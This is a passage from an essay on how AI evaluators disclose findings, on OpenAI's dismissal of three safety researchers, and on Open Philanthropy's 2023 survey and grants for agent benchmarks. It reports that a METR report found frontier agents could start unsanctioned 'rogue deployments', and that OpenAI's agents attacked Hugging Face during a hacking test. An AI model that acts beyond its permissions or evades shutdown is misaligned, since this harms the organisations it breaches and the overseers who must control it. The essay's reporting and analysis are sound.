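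Sharing findings privately, as ARC Evals offered to do in 2023, keeps known researchers informed without telling every programmer. But someone has to decide who counts as a safety researcher, and people outside that group can't check the findings.

### What evaluators disclose now

METR's rules have changed since 2023. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which covers unreleased models. Only the researchers testing such a model may see its output, and everyone at METR refers to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff even avoid confirming that they lack access to a model, since this would narrow down which ones they have.

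In 2023, METR withheld its agent code because it might help people build agents. Its agents are now public, and it eventually publishes much of its work on methods and tasks. It now keeps information secret mainly when that information belongs to AI companies, which would otherwise not share it. This change fits the wider availability of scaffolding, since anyone can now download a good scaffold.

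Companies' redactions have usually been limited. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato, a researcher there, said METR had cut some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some background on an interim report from the public version. He said that none of this affected the conclusions.

METR also reviews companies' own risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts. It did so again for its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in March METR (2026) commented on what the public version left out. This lets an outsider judge whether a company is hiding something important without making the information public.

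Reviewers can also disagree with the company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. One objection was that Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, which had a small sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic's case depended substantially on internal evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

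The most ambitious disclosure covers agents that companies use internally. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they did not yet have the means to make one very hard to shut down.

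The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. They could still redact information about themselves, and each could leave the project without the public finding out. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them, partly to keep their cooperation. In 2023, the reason for hiding comparisons had been to avoid encouraging a race.

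The report reached some of the outsiders Christiano had in mind. Secure AI Now, a campaign group, used it to argue that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. Such findings can therefore enter a policy debate, although passing a law takes much more than a campaign.

Government testers also publish detailed reports. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, released their methods and findings on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. They tested the model on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released the model.

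The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has also published an analysis of agents' behaviour while keeping the tasks private. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines runs by nine models on 71 hacking tasks to find out how agents fail and whether the test results can be trusted. ARC Evals did nearly the opposite in August 2023, releasing its tasks but holding back the transcripts. Both choices are reasonable, since ARC Evals wanted others to adopt and check a new method, while the institute needed hacking tests that developers could not train on.

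*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models. It accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security and does not ask companies to reveal everything. It also calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company is following its own policies.

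### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over how they had handled information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust".

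Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. He said the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

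The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. They feared that its internal and public statements about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the three had done.

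The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something that a policy forbids. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what rules applied to judge whether the dismissals were fair, and OpenAI has published neither.

The dispute also differs from the one ARC Evals faced in 2023 because nobody involved has argued publicly that the information would help programmers build better agents. METR released its detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, several weeks before the dismissals. The greater risk is to later investigations, because evaluators depend on employees to explain what happened, and employees who fear for their jobs may tell them less.

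## The Open Philanthropy survey and grants on measuring agents

In August 2023, ARC Evals held back part of its report, partly because safety researchers had not agreed on whether to publish such findings. A few weeks later, Ajeya Cotra asked 47 senior people in the field a similar question. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She wanted to pay researchers to build benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for language model agents.

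Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer. She thought the benefits would outweigh that harm, because with better measurements people would see how fast AI was advancing, and companies and governments could tie precautions to what it could do. The foundation could go ahead without anyone else's consent, even if she was wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

The survey was a check for the unilateralist's curse, the problem that the Center for AI Safety had illustrated with ChaosGPT. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group of people who all want the common good, any of whom can start a project that affects everyone. If each acts only on their own judgement, such projects will start more often than is best for the group, because the most optimistic person decides and has probably overestimated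 the benefits.

A vote makes such mistakes much rarer. In the earlier example of ten groups with a harmful scaffold, the chance that at least one would release it was about 84%. If the ten decided by majority vote, at least six would have to misjudge it, and the chance of release would fall to about 0.2%.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer more to the rest of the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this and points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who act without permission sometimes do a lot of good.

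Cotra's version was mild and gave nobody a veto. She mainly wanted to know whether most thoughtful people who cared about AI risk would want to stop her.

### How 30 people answered

Thirty people replied. The main question was whether the funding would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else Cotra could do with her time and the foundation's money.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
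| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

A plain "positive" meant that the respondent was about as confident as they ever got on disputed questions of AI strategy. Cotra published the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), where RFP stands for "request for proposals". She noted that 29 of the 30 respondents, including the four who had no idea, would not vote to stop the project.

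People's first reactions were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea at once and 11 felt torn. Since 25 ended up on the positive side, at least nine of them had not liked it at first. Most said they had thought about the subject for themselves, and 25 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Seventeen respondents let Cotra name them. They included Christiano and Habryka, who had argued about agents that summer, as well as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nick Bostrom, who had helped name the unilateralist's curse.

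### Reasons for and against

Four people also allowed Cotra to publish their reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, was as sure the project was good as he ever was about anything in AI strategy. His main doubt was whether Cotra had something better to do, which he thought was 50% likely.

The researcher Jonathan Uesato was also positive, and even more confident about tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests are more clearly about safety, their results are less ambiguous, and they do less to advance AI in general. A benchmark for hacking or making weapons therefore looked safer to fund than one for office work.

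Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "no idea". He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even if evaluations did reveal dangerous abilities, he saw no workable plan for what to do next. He accepted that people probably need to see what AI can do, but he would much rather the effort had gone into hard limits on the current kind of AI and into alternatives to it. Evaluations could help enforce such limits, but he did not expect people to use them that way.

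His worry about the missing plan has held up fairly well. Companies did pause some training in 2026, but they did so after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. No benchmark score had prompted a comparable step.

Habryka leaned positive, depending on what the money would pay for. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million training run that taught the most advanced language models to act in a wide variety of games, but that smaller projects adapting an existing model for less than about $1 million were probably good on balance. He did not give a view on projects between those figures.

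This fits his view that good agents would come from end-to-end training. If he is right, a large training run would speed up the most important part of agent development, while a modest test would mostly show what models could already do. But cost is only a rough guide to the danger, because a cheap experiment can produce a training method that a company then uses on a much larger scale.

### What the vote can support

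Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the project, the count would have been 25 in favour, 18 against and four undecided, so most of the people Cotra asked would still have supported it.

The choice of respondents matters more. Cotra tried to include academics, staff at AI companies, policy specialists and people close to Soares's institute, and she invited suggestions for others. But she drew up the list herself, and it included her husband, Christiano. ARC Evals could not apply for the money because of their marriage. She also gave her own opinion in the email before asking recipients for theirs. Some respondents may have been reluctant to discourage the foundation because they hoped for grants from it.

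A vote also protects only against mistakes that people make separately, so it would not help the ten groups if they had all relied on the same bad argument. People who work on AI risk read many of the same essays, so their 25 favourable answers are weaker evidence than 25 independent judgements.

The survey's biggest limitation is that Cotra asked about measuring what AI systems can do, which a respondent could favour while thinking that faster progress was simply bad. Cotra herself thought acceleration was harmful, other things being equal. Habryka was unconvinced that present-day humanity is better placed to handle very powerful AI, and was more confident than most that slowing down is good, yet he still leaned positive on measurement. Neither answer depends on an overhang or a clawback.

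The survey is therefore some evidence for Christiano's claim that most safety researchers supported sharing information, but not evidence that they supported speeding up agents. It also had no question about how much larger the benefits were than the harms, so it cannot confirm his guess of 5 to 10 times.

Respondents also saw a draft that Open Philanthropy later split into two calls, one for agent benchmarks and one for research such as controlled trials and expert forecasts. Some may have liked one half more than the other.

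### What the foundation paid for

*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced both calls on 10 November. Open Philanthropy offered between $300,000 and $3 million per benchmark project. It wanted tasks from real jobs, with the hardest tasks taking an expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores that would rise gradually as agents improved, because a benchmark gives no warning if agents fail it completely until they suddenly succeed.

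The foundation excluded projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. But it required every applicant to test at least one agent on the new tasks, and it accepted that some would improve agent design along the way. This is hard to avoid, because an accurate measurement requires a fairly good agent. A badly built one makes a model look weaker than it is, as AutoGPT may have done with GPT-4. Conjecture's complaint that no clear line separates finding an ability from creating one applies here too.

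Two of the grants went to projects whose leaders were also involved in building agents. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose group also built SWE-agent. It gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Graham Neubig, who led that project, had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source programming agent OpenDevin.

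On 12 July 2024, Effective Altruism Forum user defun (2024) objected to both grants in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, complaining that safety money was going to professors who were making agents more capable. Narasimhan's profile listed building intelligent agents as his goal, and All Hands AI wanted OpenDevin to complete software projects from start to finish without help. defun also asked whether the amounts were reasonable, given that the research group Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for six months' work leading a mathematics benchmark.

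The foundation had answered much of this in advance, in a webinar for applicants on 29 November 2023. The presenter, Max Nadeau, said that grantees would put some effort into an agent that showed accurately what existing models could do, but that most of the work should go into measurement. According to the slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, researchers could keep some benchmarks private to reduce the risk. Nadeau personally thought that, for most benchmarks, the benefits of agreement about AI's abilities and better governance outweighed the acceleration, and he referred applicants to Cotra's survey.

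That answer addresses how grantees spend their time, but defun also worried about who the grantees were. A professor who builds agents can use a new benchmark to find an agent's faults and fix them, even if the grant pays only for the tasks.

One person replied in defence of funding people who do both helpful and harmful work, as long as the money goes to the helpful part. They argued that a good benchmark is unusually easy to recognise, and that the project may take up time the recipients would have spent building agents. They also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category, since some capabilities work is among the best things people can do and some is among the worst. Although a benchmark gives developers a target, developers would probably have found a similar one elsewhere. The respondent was still mildly sceptical about the grants and expected most such projects to be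 disappointing.

### What came of the grants

The Carnegie Mellon benchmark was useful for both purposes. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with 175 tasks, internal websites and coworkers played by language models. An agent might have to build a program, or message the right finance director to settle an unclear point. Neubig was a co-author, and the team acknowledged a grant from Open Philanthropy.

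The scoring follows the foundation's wish for gradual scores part of the way. Each task has several checkpoints worth points, and an agent's score is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns six points out of ten gets 0.3. One that earns nine gets 0.45, and the last point takes it straight to 1, so a small improvement can still look like a large jump.

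In a revised version of the paper, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks. This showed outsiders that agents could already do a fair amount of simple office work but failed most longer tasks. Xu and colleagues ran every model in OpenHands, the new name for OpenDevin, so the project also gave Neubig's company a detailed test of its own product. The team released the tasks, code and results for other developers to use.

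At least one group has built on them. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a paper on general-purpose agents that use many specialised tools, started from the imaginary firm because it resembled real work more closely than other benchmarks and offered agents more possible actions.

The same kind of overlap appears in two Princeton papers. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, tests whether programming agents can handle software that involves images. The researchers thank Open Philanthropy for funding. They also tried to adapt two existing systems to the new tasks, which is the incidental work on agents that the rules allowed.

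*SWE-smith* (2025) is a harder case because it is about producing more training data for programming agents. Its acknowledgements include Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz but do not identify the grant, so the money may not have come from the benchmark call. A university project that adapts existing models probably falls on the acceptable side of Habryka's line if only its cost counts, but larger companies can also use such a method.

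Safety testers made more use of other benchmarks from the call. Coefficient Giving lists two, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, that the American and British safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. US AISI (2024) describes the tests of Claude, and both institutes used LAB-Bench again for o1. According to UK AISI, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office later ran Cybench on two open models to compare their testing methods. Cotra had hoped for this use, and it fits Uesato's preference for tests of dangerous abilities.

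Developers also used Cybench for safety. In February 2025, Anthropic began its hacking evaluations with Cybench's 40 challenges, and it added harder tests as models improved. One of these was CyberGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. None of the four published survey answers had mentioned that a test might itself do damage.

Agents also caught up with the benchmarks faster than expected. Cotra, who funded the measurements, had thought agents would need two to three years to master the new tasks. About a year after the launch, one to one and a half years looked more likely, and the results led her to shorten her forecasts for AI as a whole. One objection was that in the o1 tests, models still failed almost every Cybench task that had taken the fastest human team more than 40 minutes.

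Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. By an outside count, benchmarks and other evaluations made up about two thirds of the foundation's spending on technical AI safety that year, and most of those grants were related to this call. Survey respondents had been told to ignore other uses for the money, so their votes do not justify giving benchmarks such a large share.

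In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said the second call, for evidence other than benchmarks, had attracted much less interest. She thought benchmarks consistently make AI look more useful at work than it is. She also thought high scores alone would not lead anyone to warn of danger, because once developers master one set of tests, researchers write a harder one. She wanted companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they had a product to release, and to report how much their own AI systems were speeding up research.
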